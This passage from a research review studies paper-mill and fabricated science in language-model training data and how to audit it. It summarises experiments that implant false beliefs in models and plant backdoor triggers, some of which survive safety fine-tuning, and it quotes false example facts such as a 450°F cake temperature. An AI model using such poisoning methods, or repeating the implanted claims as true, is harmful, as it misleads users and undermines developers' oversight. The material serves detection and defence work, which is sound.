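A model may repeat a false claim without using it in other tasks, so Slocum and colleagues checked whether the implanted facts affected related tasks, persisted when challenged, and resembled ordinary knowledge inside the model. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, then judged whether its answers were consistent with the false temperature.

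The implanted facts, except for the absurd ones, usually carried over to such tasks. They also persisted when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false, and when a second model argued against them over four turns. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

The researchers examined the models with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted facts as true. A stricter probe, trained with examples of implanted facts, could separate most of them from genuine knowledge but missed the most plausible ones.

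The false facts that Tian and Rizoiu planted had a much shallower effect. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. The researchers then asked the models yes-or-no questions, such as whether France's capital was one of four listed cities, and used the answers to pick a capital from eight options. Those answers led to the false capital only 3% to 21% of the time, 2 to 14 percentage points more often than for models trained on true statements.

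Variety in the training documents may explain much of this difference. Tian and Rizoiu used short statements built from templates, while Slocum and colleagues used many kinds of document. When Slocum and colleagues instead used paraphrases of one text, their model still gave the false answer to direct questions but applied it less in related tasks. A hundred near-identical mill papers might therefore do less lasting damage than a single fabricated study that reviews, news reports and clinical guidelines discuss.

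Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal the damage. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a model trained on false capitals scored only 0.3 points lower than one trained on true ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Alber and colleagues' poisoned medical models also matched clean ones on standard medical tests. An earlier study, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, directly altered a model's weights to insert 1,025 false biomedical facts, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks.

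### Whether labels prevent learning

Labelling a document as false does little to stop a model from learning its claims. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also pointed out which parts were false. Both notices weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. When asked directly, the model could easily tell from the notice that a document was false.

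Only a different kind of training fully prevented the belief. The researchers presented the material as chats and told the model to pretend the false fact was true. When they later removed this instruction, the model no longer gave the false answer.

*Represented but misread* (2026) suggests one reason why a label might fail. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, before any fine-tuning, the general internal signal for truth tracked whether a city and a country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". Both models answered questions about negated statements badly until they were fine-tuned. If a model treats a disclaimer similarly, it could learn the association that the disclaimer denies. The study did not test disclaimers, so this is a guess, and the newer OLMo 3 and Qwen3 handled negation well even before fine-tuning.

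A retraction notice probably has a weaker effect than these labels. It is often a separate document missing from the training corpus, and it may describe a paper as unreliable without identifying what is false. No one has trained models on papers with and without retraction notices to measure the difference.

Stating the correct information seems more promising. The models trained on corrected bushfire posts rarely claimed arson arrests. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes that 5% to 10% of the fine-tuning text consist of false claims marked as false and paired with corrections.

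The apparent authority of a source made no difference in training either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the model learned the false facts equally well from each version. Research agents, by contrast, adopted planted conclusions more often when the documents carried a prestigious name.

### Model collapse

AI-written text could also damage models even when it contains no particular falsehood. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and the output eventually became repetitive and nonsensical.

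A model trained on another model's output can lose rare topics by chance. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 documents to train its successor, the chance that none mentions the disease is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If none does, later models have no way to learn about it.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that performance kept getting worse when generated data replaced the existing training data in each generation, but not when it was added to that data. Real training corpora are closer to the second case, because developers still have the older human-written papers. Keeping those papers protects against the loss of rare content, but it does not stop a model from learning a false claim in a newly added paper.

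### What filtering, weighting and fine-tuning remove

Developers' rule-based filters would catch little fabricated science. Zhang, Rando and colleagues expect that their false comparisons would also pass most of these filters, but they did not test this. Some planted text may still drop out before training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how much text planted in public discussion sections survives web crawling and data cleaning, and concludes that these sections are a possible route into training data.

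Developers could also remove retracted papers, but this would leave most mill papers in place, because journals have retracted only a minority of the suspected ones.

A classifier could remove more fabricated papers from training data. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 cancer papers come from mills. With the accuracy that Scancar and colleagues reported, their classifier would remove 87 of these and 36 of the 900 genuine papers. This would reduce the share of mill papers from 10% to 1.5% (13 of the remaining 877). The genuine papers it removed might come disproportionately from China. Nobody has trained a model on a corpus filtered this way to see whether its answers improve.

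Weighting by source means showing a model text from trusted sources more often and from doubtful ones less often. Results from Churina and colleagues suggest this could help, since the models gave far fewer false answers when false statements made up 10% of the text instead of half. But weighting would change the ratio of true to false papers only if the two came from different sources. If a journal publishes both, giving it less weight reduces both equally. None of these experiments tested weighting directly.

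Ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove what a model learned earlier. After Zhang, Rando and colleagues gave their models standard training to be helpful and safe, the models still made the false comparisons and still responded to the gibberish trigger. The training did remove a trigger meant to make the models answer harmful requests. In the study by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Training on clean text that never mentions the false claim may not help at all. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, it increased the number of prompts that produced the false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165.

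Training on the correct facts works much better, but it can leave damage that direct comparisons don't reveal. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models first on false capitals, then on the true ones. The models then preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but their answers in the card game led to the right capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models never trained on the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same training on the true ones.

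The effect was much milder when the original training included both the true and the false statements. After correction, those models scored 82.7% in the game and did not consistently do worse than models that had seen only true statements. Most scientific fields are closer to this case, since fabricated papers appear alongside genuine ones.

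## Measuring fabricated literature in training data

Nobody has published an estimate of how much paper-mill output a named pretraining corpus contains. The closest published audit is Gracia's count of retracted papers in peS2o, which omits mill papers that journals have not retracted. Researchers could use six methods to measure contamination, but the methods measure different things.

| Method | What it needs | What it measures |
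|---|---|---|
| Matching retracted papers | An open corpus and a list of retractions | Known bad papers in the corpus |
| Counting marker phrases | An open corpus and a list of odd phrases | Documents that contain a known error |
| Classifying a sample | The text of a random sample, and expert readers | Estimated share of papers from mills |
| Excess over an earlier period | Reliable dates and an unchanged measuring tool | Growth since that period |
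| Probing a model | Access to the model | Whether it repeats particular inventions |
| Training paired models | An open corpus and enough computing power to train twice | Effect on the model's answers |

### Matching retracted papers

Gracia searched peS2o by title and year for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. He used only papers with a unique title of at least 30 characters. Claude, an AI model, checked 30 of the matches, and 25 were correct, which was below the standard Gracia had set. He then had Claude check 150 more, of which 145 were correct, and reduced his 12,651 raw matches in proportion, to about 12,229.

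The corpus contained about 48% of the retracted papers in health and biology, compared with about 17% of those in other subjects. The overall average of one in three therefore understates the exposure of a model trained on this corpus to retracted medical research.

About 2,700 papers, or 22% of the matches, have notices that cite a paper mill or manipulated peer review. This is a minimum count of mill papers and closely related cases.

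### Counting marker phrases

An auditor can also search a corpus for wording that sound papers almost never contain. *Tortured phrases* (2021) introduced this approach, searching the Dimensions index for 30 such phrases. It warns that some, such as "enormous information", have innocent uses, and that the index ignores punctuation, so a search can match words from two different sentences.

The best-documented marker is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two unrelated errors. In the 1950s, *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two papers with "vegetative" in one column and "electron microscopy" in the next, and digitisation software later read across the gap and joined the words. Then, in 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts.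 This was probably a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

In November 2022, a Russian chemist who posts on PubPeer under a pseudonym pointed out the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, searched Google Scholar and found more examples, mostly by authors in Iran. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that the ibuprofen paper matched a Farsi advert on Telegram for author places. Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in another paper as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

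Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models passages from the 1950s papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The researchers compared developers' disclosures about their training data and identified the web archive Common Crawl as the most likely source. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, they could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper.

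The test suggests that the models learned the error from the badly scanned pages, since the prompts came from those pages. It does not show that they learned anything from paper mills. The phrase also does not prove that AI wrote a paper, because the first two Iranian papers containing it appeared before GPT-3. A count of the phrase in a recent corpus would also include news reports about it. Snoswell and colleagues note that a keyword filter would delete these reports along with the bad papers.

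Phrase lists also miss most of the papers they are meant to find, because nobody can search for a phrase until someone has noticed it. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found tortured phrases in 2 of 101 sampled papers (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 7%). The Problematic Paper Screener found only nine more among the 7,375 papers the study started with. The sample's rate implies nearly 150 such papers in total, and even the bottom of the interval implies about 15.

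### Classifying a sample and correcting for errors

A classifier can find papers that contain no known error, but an auditor has to correct its count for two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of mill papers that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of genuine papers that it leaves alone. The flagged papers consist of the mill papers it caught and the genuine papers it flagged by mistake:

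flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Scancar and colleagues flagged 9.87% of cancer papers. Their abstract reports an accuracy of 0.91 and no other performance figure. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.91, the true share of fabricated papers would be (0.0987 + 0.91 − 1) / (0.91 + 0.91 − 1) = 0.0087 / 0.82, or about 1.1%, and about nine in ten flagged papers would be genuine.

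But accuracy combines the two measures. The full study reports each measure separately for both of its test sets (the papers held back from training and the image experts' set).

| Values used | Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if 9.87% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy for both | 91% | 91% | 1.1% |
| First test set | 86.6% (239 of 276) | 95.6% (263 of 275) | 6.7% |
| Second test set | 87.2% (2,698 of 3,094) | 99.1% (3,073 of 3,100) | 10.4% |

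Specificity accounts for almost all of the difference. Genuine papers far outnumber mill papers, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. If specificity were below about 90.1%, false alarms alone could explain every flag, and the formula would give a negative answer. The figure from the first test set rests on only 12 false alarms, and chance variation in that number could put the true share anywhere from about 3% to 9%.

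### Why the classifier may not transfer

The correction works only if the classifier performs as well on the corpus as it did in testing, which is doubtful for several reasons.

The classifier's genuine examples came mostly from a few countries and prestigious journals, so it could score well partly by recognising where a paper came from. *Retractions Revisited* (2026), a study of language in fraudulent papers, made a stricter comparison by pairing each of 800 papers retracted for fraud with an unretracted paper from the same journal and year, usually on the same topic. A classifier tested on these pairs could not rely on the journal's style, but some of the unretracted papers might be undetected fakes.

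Chinese papers are the largest source of uncertainty, since they make up 68% of those flagged. The estimated share of Chinese cancer papers that come from mills depends on how often the classifier wrongly flags genuine Chinese papers. The share is about 40% if it flags 1% of them and about 23% if it flags 20%. The mill papers that the classifier missed in testing can't be used to estimate this error rate, because they only show how well it detects mill papers. Chinese authors wrote 90% of the missed papers. Across the two test sets, 47% of all papers had Chinese first authors. If only about 5% of the genuine papers did, as in training, then Chinese authors wrote about 89% of the mill papers, and the classifier would have missed Chinese mill papers about as often as others.

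The training examples also included only fakes that journals had caught, and the largest group came from Wiley, mostly through its subsidiary Hindawi. A paper mill that used other templates or publishers may have left no examples. Retraction takes years, so the examples never include the newest fabrication methods.

Finally, a training corpus contains kinds of documents that the classifier was not trained on. Scancar and colleagues excluded reviews and clinical trials because they expected mills to use different templates for them. They also removed non-English and unusually short abstracts. A corpus of scientific PDFs contains all of these, from every field, and its text includes conversion errors that clean PubMed abstracts lack.

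### Excess over an earlier period

Zhao and colleagues counted only the rise in unmatched references since late 2022, so they didn't have to decide which ones were hallucinated. When they needed to study individual references, they assigned each unmatched one a probability of being hallucinated.

An auditor could do the same with a training corpus by sorting documents by date and measuring how the rate of some fault changes. This wouldn't work for references in peS2o, because the corpus has almost no reference lists. Gracia found a reference list in only 3 of the 3,001 papers he checked.

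Reference lists in corpora are usually extracted from PDFs, which can cause large errors. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) corrects his own audit of 50 survey papers about language models. He had first reported that 17.0% of their citations could not be traced, and attributed this to hallucination. When he read the references from the papers' source files instead, he found 13 fabricated ones among 9,012, or 0.14%. The original software had captured extra text after valid DOIs, so they did not resolve, and had extracted no citations at all from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 citations originally labeled as phantoms matched a fabricated reference.

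A constant error of this kind would cancel out in a comparison of two periods. But if a developer changed its PDF converter between those periods, the change would look like a rise or fall in fabrication.

False dates would also distort the result. For example, some 2026 fabrications on Zenodo are backdated and would be counted in the earlier period. DataCite's registration times would be safer to use than the dates printed on the documents.

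A bigger problem is that no earlier period is free of mill papers. Mills were growing rapidly before chatbots, so an excess since 2022 would measure only the growth since then and miss the papers they had already published.

### Probing a model for invented entities

Someone without access to the training corpus can ask the model about people, diseases or findings that exist only in fabricated papers. Brzozowski and Chung instead collected names that models invent and then searched for them in published papers.

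An audit would need a comparison group of invented terms that nobody had published, which the bixonimania experiment lacked. *PhantomBench* (2026) shows how to make plausible terms by combining parts of real words, such as "entermolecule" from "enteric" and "macromolecule". If a model accepts 40 of 100 published inventions as real and 38 of 100 unpublished inventions, contamination probably explains very little of its acceptance.

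These tests find only inventions that the auditor already knows about. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, developed a method that can recover unknown ones. It compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. At each step, it chooses the next token from scores that exaggerate the difference between them:

score = (1 + β) × log P(fine-tuned) − β × log P(base).

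With β set to 1, a token gets a high score if the fine-tuned model assigns it a high probability and the base model does not. The researchers gave the models an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", and collected 50 passages from each.

The method was tested on 20 models that Slocum and colleagues had trained on false facts. One language model summarised each set of passages, and another scored the summary from 1 to 5. A score of 4 meant the summary had two to four exact names, numbers or other details. The average score was at least 4 for 16 of the 20 models. An older method, which needs access to the models' internal activity, averaged 2.42.

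The method also recovered Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert Claude often uses, though nobody had meant to plant her. She appeared in 49% of the recovered passages but in only 0.5% of the documents about cake baking, so her frequency in the passages was not a reliable guide to her frequency in the training data.

Brzozowski and colleagues had two advantages that an auditor of pretraining would lack. The model learned each false fact from thousands of documents in a narrow round of training, whereas a fabricated paper may appear once among trillions of tokens. They also had a copy of the model from before that training, and a pretrained model has no such earlier version.

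### Training with and without the suspect papers

The most direct way to measure the effect on a model's answers is to train two models that differ only in whether their corpus includes the suspect papers. Deleting the papers would also remove text about their subjects, so an auditor should replace them with genuine papers of similar length and topic. Repeating both runs with different random starting points would show how much the answers vary by chance.

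Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models this way to study memorisation. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, and the corpora had 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into one corpus of each pair, and randomly chose whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Randomising the number of copies separates the effect of repetition from the effects of the text's own properties, such as its simplicity.

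In experiments by Wei and colleagues, models memorized a text better when its copies made up a larger share of the corpus, and could forget text that appeared only early in training. Auditors therefore need to know how often and when each suspect paper appears in training. The experiments did not insert false science, but researchers could use the same design with randomly chosen paper-mill articles, varying the number of copies of each.

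Training large models twice is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the result from a single model. An influence function estimates how the model's error on an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly less. In its standard form,

influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document),

where each g is a gradient, the direction in which a text pushes the model's weights, and H describes how the error curves around the trained weights. Calculating H exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers approximate it.

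Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked three approximations of training-data influence against actual retraining. They removed every training example of a fact or grammatical pattern, trained a second model on the rest, and tested whether the influence scores pointed to the removed text. The highest-scoring documents were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or pattern. In an earlier study they cite, the 500 most influential documents included ones that supported the fact in only 30% to 55% of cases.

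Researchers could therefore use the scores to choose which papers to investigate, but not to prove that one of them caused an answer. Sindlinger and colleagues also note that the underlying approach tends to miss the combined effect of a group of documents. This is a serious weakness when studying mill papers, which may do most of their harm collectively.

### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know how much of a corpus of one million scientific papers comes from paper mills. The corpus contains 500,000 papers from a journal archive, 100,000 PDFs from the web and 400,000 preprints. All figures in this example are invented.

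1. **Sample by source.** The auditor draws 2,000 papers at random from each source. A single sample from the whole corpus would contain only about 200 web PDFs, too few to show how the classifier performs on them.
2. **Classify.** The classifier flags 250 of the 2,000 journal papers.
3. **Adjudicate by hand.** Experts who don't know which papers were flagged read the full texts and check images, genetic sequences and authors. They read all 250 flagged papers and judge that 160 come from mills. They also read 350 of the 1,750 unflagged papers, a random fifth, and find eight from mills. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 40 missed papers.
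4. **Correct.** The sample therefore contains about 200 mill papers, of which the classifier caught 160, so its sensitivity is 80%. It wrongly flagged 90 of the 1,800 genuine papers, so its specificity is 95%. The auditor then runs it on the whole journal archive, where it flags 11.75%. The true share is (0.1175 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 9%.

The same steps for the other sources give different error rates:

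| Source | Papers | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share | Mill papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal archive | 500,000 | 11.75% | 80% | 95% | 9% | 45,000 |
| PDFs from the web | 100,000 | 22% | 70% | 90% | 20% | 20,000 |
| Preprints | 400,000 | 2.5% | 50% | 98% | 1% | 4,000 |

In total, 69,000 papers come from mills, or 6.9% of the corpus, compared with 9.1% that the classifier flagged.

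The preprint estimate is weak because it depends on a specificity of 98%, and the sample is too small to distinguish that from 97.3% or 98.5%. The true share could therefore be anything from zero to about 2%. The auditor could narrow this range by having experts read more preprints, but not by running the classifier on more of them.

Auditors need to read unflagged papers. In İlter's corrected audit, the first automatic pass put only 5 of the 13 fabricated references in the categories meant to catch fakes. Experts will be unable to tell whether some papers are fake, so the auditor should report the result twice, counting all of these papers first as genuine and then as fake. İlter did this for four unresolved references, which could have raised his rate only from 0.14% to 0.19%. The range would probably be much wider for mill papers, because a reader can rarely prove that an experiment did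 not happen.

### Papers, tokens and answers

The next step is to convert the paper counts into tokens, since a model learns from the papers' text. If mill papers average 6,000 tokens, genuine preprints 15,000, and other genuine papers 8,000, the 69,000 mill papers contain 414 million of the corpus's 10.6 billion tokens, or 3.9%.

The auditor must also count how many times the model trains on each paper. Suppose the developer trains the model on the journal archive twice, and the web collection contains three copies of every PDF. Mill papers then account for 924 million of 16.1 billion tokens, or 5.8%.

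The same corpus is therefore 6.9% mill papers by number of documents, 3.9% by tokens before repetition and 5.8% by tokens after repetition. An audit should state which measure it uses.

These percentages don't measure how much the suspect papers affect the model's answers. That effect also depends on how much true text contradicts each false claim. To measure it, the auditor would have to train models with and without the suspect papers and ask both about the claims in them.

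Simpler comparisons can mislead. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, found 91 retracted papers in Dolma, an open corpus used to train the Olmo models, and wrote questions about 141 of their claims. OLMo-3-7B's answers exactly matched the papers' claims on 88% of one set of questions, but the researchers had used the same model to select those questions. Meta's Llama 3, whose training data are not public, scored 85% on the same set. Both models may have learned the claims from the papers or other texts, or guessed well from the wording.

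The same study shows why an auditor should ask about a claim in several ways. One unlearning method lowered OLMo's score from 88% to 45% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 85% to 78% on different questions about the same claims.

Finding errors in a corpus also does not prove that they changed a model trained on it. Gracia compared a legal language model with the general model it was built from, using 1,602 pairs of uncorrected and corrected passages from European Union law. The legal model's training collection contained many of the errors, so he expected it to prefer the uncorrected passages more often than the general model did. It preferred them in 53.0% of pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model, a difference that could be due to chance.

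### What closed corpora hide

Researchers can run all six methods on a model whose developer publishes its training data. With such access, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) checked 200,000 passages generated by open models against the models' complete training corpora. The largest corpus, Dolma 3, has about 6 trillion tokens, and its search index takes up 52 terabytes.

Outsiders can study a closed model only through its answers to their questions. They cannot find out whether a particular fabricated paper was in the corpus, how many copies there were or whether a filter removed it. They also cannot tell why a model fails to recognise a retraction. The models in Thelwall's test missed most retractions, even though the articles were ones that had attracted the most attention online. The retraction notices might have been missing from the training data, or the models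 might have learned nothing from them, and each problem would need a different remedy.

Outsiders have tried to reconstruct some closed training sets, but Snoswell and colleagues report that copyright takedowns have hindered this work. Developers could run the audit themselves and publish the sampling method, error rates and results without releasing any of the papers.

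## Which records are costly to forge

Experts reading a suspect paper often cannot tell whether the experiment took place, because they see only what the authors wrote. Records that other people keep can help, such as a hospital committee's file on a trial or a telescope's observing log. But a record separates genuine from fabricated work only if faking it takes a forger much more money or effort than obtaining it takes an honest researcher. A journal's publication fee fails this test, however high, because everyone pays the same.

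### When a signal is believable

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can identify productive workers before hiring them. Employers look at signals, Spence's term for characteristics that applicants can change, such as education. He showed that a signal distinguishes productive applicants only if acquiring it costs them less than it costs the others.

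In his example, workers are worth either 1 or 2 to an employer. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level y* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will not study if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive ones will if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold only when y* is between 1 and 2. If y* is 0.8, everyone studies, and if it is 2.5, nobody does, so in either case the signal carries no information.

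Forgers will pass a journal's checks on its authors if those checks are very light, but very heavy checks will drive honest authors to other journals. *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), a report from STM, the publishers' association behind the Integrity Hub, warns that some researchers might move to whichever journals check least.

Publishing also differs from Spence's job market in ways that help forgers. An employer eventually finds out how productive a worker is, but an editor may never learn whether an experiment happened, so a worthless signal can keep its reputation for years. A forger can also reuse a false record. If it costs F to set up, plus m for each of the n papers that use it, then

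cost per paper = F/n + m.

A fake journal website that cost $2,000 to build would add only $2 to the cost of each of 1,000 papers.

### Why invented colleagues cannot vouch for one another

In *The Sybil Attack*, the computer scientist John Douceur studied what happens when one party can easily pose as many. Some computer networks keep copies of a file on several strangers' machines, so that no single dishonest owner can destroy it. That protection fails if one owner secretly runs all the machines, which Douceur called a Sybil attack.

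A member of such a network can learn about a newcomer from a trusted authority, by testing the newcomer directly, or from members it has already accepted. Douceur proved that testing and vouching both fail without an authority, except under unrealistic conditions:

- **Testing.** The network could make every newcomer solve a hard puzzle. An attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest member can then pass as ρ members. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for one identity after another, without limit.
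- **Vouching.** The network could accept anyone whom q existing members vouch for. Once attackers control q accepted identities, they can vouch for as many more as they like. If honest members do not coordinate the timing of their tests, even one weak attacker can obtain one identity for every q honest members. With 100 honest members and q = 5, that is 20 identities.

Co-authorship and citation are forms of vouching. If a reader trusts anyone with five accepted co-authors, five ghost authors who have been accepted could vouch for a thousand more. Douceur concluded that a large system needs an authority to tie each identity to one real party, and warned that designers often rely on such an authority without noticing. For instance, an editor who trusts a university email address relies on whoever runs the university's accounts.

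*SybilGuard*, a later system, uses the pattern of ties in a social network to limit the damage from fake identities without a central authority. An attacker can invent any number of people but has more trouble persuading real people to form ties with them. This helps less in science, where paper mills sell co-authorship with strangers for a few hundred dollars.

### Twelve records compared

| Record | Who writes it | What the author controls | Cost of a false one | Documented forgery or weakness |
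|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI | A publisher or repository, through Crossref or DataCite | On an open repository, the document and its description | Nothing, with a free Zenodo account | 1,655 fake records on Zenodo |
| Publication date | The publisher or uploader; the registry's server adds its own | The typed date | Nothing for the typed date; a corrupt insider for the server's | Zenodo papers uploaded in 2026 but dated 2020–2023 |
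| ORCID profile | The researcher; member organisations can add items | Name, and any jobs, degrees and works they enter | An email address | Spam profiles that promote unrelated websites |
| Institutional email | The institution's IT staff | Nothing, unless the domain is a lookalike | A domain name, a stolen password or a corrupt insider | The verified profile of "Mei-Lin Zhang" |
| Journal indexing | The index's staff | Nothing directly | A place in a lax journal, or a copy of an indexed journal's website | Hijacked journals in Scopus |
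| Peer review | Reviewers and an editor, usually in private | Often the names and addresses of suggested reviewers | An email address or a bribe | Fake reviewers for about 50 BioMed Central papers |
| Staff directory | The institution | Often their own biography | A job or a corrupt insider; only a website if the institution is fake | The Burke Institute's "experts" who had never heard of it |
| Grant record | The funder | The proposal, and the acknowledgement in the paper | A winning proposal; nothing for a false acknowledgement | The invented funder of the bixonimania preprints |
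| Ethics approval | A hospital or university committee | The application, and the statement in the paper | A convincing application; nothing for a false statement | Nearly 90 papers by one anaesthetist |
| Prospective trial registration | The investigator; the registry adds dates | Almost everything except those dates | Little money, but years of planning ahead | Clinics' listings for unproven stem-cell treatments |
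| Deposited raw data | The researcher; the repository adds a date | All the data | Skilled work, if the data must survive checks | False patient data in trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* |
| Shared facility's log | Facility staff and the instrument's software | The proposal and the sample labels | Instrument time or a corrupt insider | Often private, so readers cannot check it |

The institution's own file is the only hard-to-fake record of a grant, ethics approval or facility use, since anyone can claim these in a paper. In 2011 a group of journal editors announced the retraction of nearly 90 articles by the German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt because the state medical association could find no ethics approval for the studies, a problem nobody could have discovered from the articles alone.

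Trial registries work differently, because the investigator writes nearly the whole entry. The registry adds the registration date and a history of later changes. A forger can register an imaginary trial, but has to do so before the trial supposedly began, which is inconvenient for a paper mill that writes papers to order. Registration is also not an endorsement. Clinics selling unproven stem-cell treatments have used ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, to list studies that patients pay to join.

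Anyone can upload raw data for free, but inventing realistic data is hard. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist who screened trials for the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 submitted between 2017 and 2020. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials (44%) for which he had individual patients' records, but in only 6 of the other 373 (2%), for which he had only summaries. The two groups were not alike, because the journal had requested some of the records after becoming suspicious. Even so, a checker can examine far more in a spreadsheet of invented patients, including whether rows repeat, than in a table of averages. Better software for generating realistic data would reduce this advantage.

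Facility logs come closest to satisfying Spence's condition. An honest researcher who uses a telescope or sequencing centre gets the log entry as a by-product. A forger without a corrupt insider would have to book the instrument and run something on it, and would then have paid for much of the experiment they were trying to avoid. The main obstacle is that few papers link to a log entry that outsiders can read. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Honest Signaling and Research Integrity* mentions a project by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the publishing organisation CHORUS to improve the tracking of facility use.

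Peer review gives much weaker evidence that work took place. Retraction Watch's *The Peer Review Scam* (2014) reports that authors had recommended fake reviewers for about 50 papers at BioMed Central, five of which had already been published. Real reviewers also miss things. The Swiss magazine Horizons describes a November 2025 article on autism in *Scientific Reports* with an AI-generated infographic that included the words "Medical frymbial" and human legs poking through solid objects.

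A journal's standing is still somewhat informative. Scientific American's *Science Sting Exposes Corrupt Journal Publishers* describes a 2017 sting in which researchers invented an academic and applied for editorial positions in her name. Forty-eight journals, nearly all of them predatory, offered her a position, but none of the 120 legitimate ones did. The sting tested how journals choose editors, not how well they judge papers, and paper mills do place papers in legitimate journals.

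### Typed dates and server dates

An uploader can type any publication date, but a registry's server records when the registration request arrives. To get a 2021 server date in 2026, a forger would need to have registered something in 2021 or to corrupt someone at the registry. The backdated Zenodo papers were discovered through their server dates.

A registry's server date proves only that the record existed by then. Publishers register DOIs for papers they printed decades earlier, so a late date can be innocent. An early date can mislead if the owner can replace the file or its description afterwards. The date is therefore much stronger evidence when the registry also keeps every version, or stores a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits them.

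The age of an account is useful for similar reasons. STM advises caution about an identity created shortly before its use, and gives more credit to one that has existed for years. But forgers can create accounts early and wait. *SybilGuard* makes the same objection to reputation systems, since a false identity can behave well at first and attack later.

### Hijacked journals and lookalike domains

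A journal's title and its ISSN, the registration number for serial publications, are public, so anyone can copy them. Hijackers build a website under a real journal's name, or take over a web address that the journal has let lapse, and charge authors to publish there. The fake journals in the Zenodo case also used real ISSNs.

Hijackers can also get their articles into selective indexes. Anna Abalkina, who co-wrote *BuyTheBy*, identified at least 67 hijacked journals that got into Scopus between 2013 and September 2023. Scopus had indexed unauthorised articles for 33 of them, its profiles of another 23 linked to the hijackers' websites, and the remaining 11 had both problems. Hijackers can sell papers to many customers after one successful hijacking, so the cost per paper soon becomes trivial.

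Researchers' names are just as easy to copy. Dominy (2026) reports in *Identity Theft in Academia* that predatory journals publish papers under the names of reputable scientists to impress potential customers.

Email addresses have a similar weakness, since even a verified address may use a domain that only resembles a university's. STM's invented example is an address ending in "plausible-uni.org". A forger could register such a domain cheaply and create addresses for any number of invented professors. Checking the domain against a trusted list of institutions' domains would catch this, but not a stolen password or a dishonest administrator who creates accounts on the real domain.

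STM asked 12 publishers for educated guesses, not data, about how often they saw ten methods of identity fraud. Fake addresses from general email services ranked first, lookalike institutional domains fourth, stolen institutional accounts eighth and compromised administrators last. The order might change if journals stopped accepting general email addresses, because forgers currently have little need for the harder methods.

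### Identity checks in 2026

STM began work on researchers' identities in late 2023 and released a draft Researcher Identity Verification Framework in March 2025. The framework separates whether users are who they say they are from whether their claims about their work are credible, two questions that editors often treat as one. A passport check is very good evidence of identity but no evidence that the person does research. STM still prefers a verified person with no record to an impressive record that nobody can link to a person, because editors can at least hold the verified person to account.

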